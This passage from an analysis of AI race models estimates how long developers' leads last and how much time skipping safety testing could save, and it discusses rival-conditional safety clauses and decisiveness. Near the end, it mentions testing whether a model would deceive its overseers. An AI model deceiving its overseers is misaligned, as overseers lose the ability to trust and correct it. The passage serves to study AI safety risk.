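If the players' luck is independent, the leader should play safe and let the trailing player gamble. If they share their luck, the leader can protect its lead by copying whatever the trailing player does. The leader prefers copying once the correlation between the two outcomes exceeds one half. The trailing player then wants to do the opposite of the leader, so both have to be unpredictable. Nieken and Sliwka report that participants in their laboratory experiment mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

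This supports two ideas from the race models: people who know they are behind will gamble, and luck that competitors share does not help the one who is behind. But the risky option in this tournament makes a player's score more variable without raising it on average. An AI developer takes a similar risk when it bets on an untried training method. Skimping in the race model is different, because a developer that cancels its safety tests is certain to gain time but takes on a danger unrelated to its score.

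Fernández Domingos and Han reviewed tournament experiments and report that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win, when the winner takes more of the prize, and when taking risks improves their relative performance. The last result is the closest laboratory support for Armstrong and colleagues' finding about μ, which measures how widely teams' capabilities vary compared with how much a team gains by skimping on safety.

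### How long AI developers' leads last

Estimating μ for real AI developers requires knowing how far apart they are in time and how much time a developer could save by dropping its precautions. The time gap between developers is easier to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

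Other gaps are longer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Converting points on the index into months adds some uncertainty. The four-month gap for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points, or 2 points a month. Over a longer period, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take more than six months. Epoch AI also estimates that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, so a given gap in points now represents about half as much time as it did before.

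The seven-week figure describes individual models, and a company that replaces its own leading model keeps its lead. The figure also depends on release dates, so it misses any stronger models that companies have not released.

### How much time skimping could save

The second quantity is harder to determine. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer and better aligned after training it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's newer models for safety had only days to do so, compared with months in the past.

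Neither figure shows how long full safety would take. The six months included work that made GPT-4 more useful, and a few days of testing may leave out precautions that a careful developer would take. But together they make it reasonable to consider time savings of between a few weeks and half a year.

We can combine these savings with the seven-week lead in a rough calculation. Suppose four developers are serious competitors, the best leads the second best by seven weeks on average, and capabilities are spread evenly. With four developers, the whole range of capability is five times the average lead, or 35 weeks. We get μ by dividing this range by the time a developer would save by dropping every precaution. The table uses the 2013 formulas with an enmity of 1 and no luck.

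| Time saved by dropping all precautions | μ | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 8.75 | 0% | 1% | 20% |
| 13 weeks | 2.7 | 33% | 46% | 51% |
| 26 weeks | 1.3 | 66% | 73% | 73% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that an AI built with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. They also depend heavily on enmity, and halving it lowers the 51% in the middle row to 31%. The calculation is more useful for showing what the danger depends on. If skimping on precautions saves a month, most of the danger disappears unless developers can see exactly how close their rivals are, but if it saves half a year, the race is dangerous whatever they know.

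Whether a leading developer has time for full precautions depends as much on which rival it faces as on how long the precautions take. If they took 13 weeks, an American leader could have completed them and stayed ahead of the best Chinese developer even when its lead was smallest. If they took 26 weeks, its average lead would have been long enough, but its smallest would not. On these figures, an American developer has more reason to skimp on precautions because of American rivals than because of Chinese ones.

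Another difficulty is that the index reflects developers' scores, meaning how far they have got after choosing their precautions, whereas μ describes their capabilities. In the model, with public information and an enmity of 1, a leader that is less than fully safe uses its entire lead for precautions, so the two best scores are equal. A very close race on the index could therefore mean that the developers are equally capable, or that the leader is much more capable and is using its advantage to be careful. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require a record of each developer's precautions.

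GPT-4's history fits the second pattern to some extent. OpenAI spent months on precautions for GPT-4, which then led for a year. After leads had shrunk to weeks, there were reports of much shorter tests. The "Racing to the Precipice" model predicts this, since a leader's safety level rises with its lead. But OpenAI could not have known in 2022 how long GPT-4 would stay ahead, and experience and better tools may also have made testing faster.

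### Precautions that depend on rivals

Some AI developers' safety rules take rivals' conduct into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar provision in 2025.

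These clauses confirm that developers see their precautions as partly conditional on what others do. This matches what the race models assume and how people seemed to behave in the Safe and Unsafe game. But in the race model a team cuts safety because it would otherwise lose, while the clauses rest on the argument that if a dangerous system is already available, a second one adds little danger. A developer could accept that argument even if it did not care about winning.

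The clauses also do not show how much a developer would gain by using them, so they do not help in estimating μ. It would help to know when developers invoked such a clause, what they dropped and how much sooner they released a model as a result.

### Whether a lead turns into a lasting advantage

Estimating decisiveness, m, requires knowing how often the leading developer goes on to win and how much a larger lead raises its chances. The record so far suggests that being ahead on the index does little to determine who wins. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook even GPT-4, which had led for a year.

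Users also see only small differences between the leading models. On the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the top four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The Arena's ratings follow the Elo system from chess, which uses the same logistic rule as the difference-form contest. Under this rule, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI meant that its model would win about 53% of votes between the two, and its 79-point lead over the Chinese company DeepSeek meant that it would win about 61%.

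If winning the race means attracting customers, figures like these point to low decisiveness. Gan's fitted value does too, since it implies that a seven-week head start would raise a lab's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 53%. But Gan chose that value to match an assumed pace of research and did not measure it.

However, Armstrong and colleagues worry about a race for an AI so powerful that the first team to build it gains a decisive advantage. Past changes of lead are poor evidence about how such a race would end. If a sufficiently advanced AI could do most of the work of building its successor, a lead of a few weeks might grow instead of shrinking, and the final stage could be far more decisive than anything on the index so far.

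Researchers could still learn from the early part of the race by recording each developer's lead at regular intervals and checking who was ahead a year later in capability, revenue and computing power. The steepness of the relationship between the earlier lead and the later position would give an estimate of m for each kind of advantage. A steepening relationship would be a warning that the race was becoming more decisive. But with only a handful of leading developers, the estimates would be very uncertain for years.

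### Safety work that improves the product

All of these estimates assume that precautions slow a developer down. Some precautions may instead help it compete, as Brundage's objection in the first section suggested. Customers want models that follow instructions, avoid mistakes and don't leak their data. Stanford HAI notes that as the leading models converge, competition is shifting towards cost and reliability, so work on reliability could help a developer win. If most safety work were like this, the trade-off at the centre of the race model would be much weaker than it looks.

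The objection is strong against the upper end of the range of testing times. If half of a 26-week programme of safety work were worth doing anyway, skimping would save a developer only 13 weeks. In the calculation above, μ would then double and the risk with public information would fall from 73% to 51%.

Customer demand gives developers only a partial incentive to take precautions, because customers can reward only the precautions whose benefits they notice. They will notice if a model keeps making mistakes in their spreadsheets, but they are much less likely to notice whether its developer spent an extra month checking that it wouldn't deceive its overseers or help someone make a biological weapon, particularly if the test finds nothing wrong. The benefit of that month goes mostly to people who aren't customers, while the developer bears the whole delay. To estimate the model's parameter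 μ properly, researchers would have to separate the precautions that customers reward from those they don't, and count only the time a developer would save by dropping the latter.
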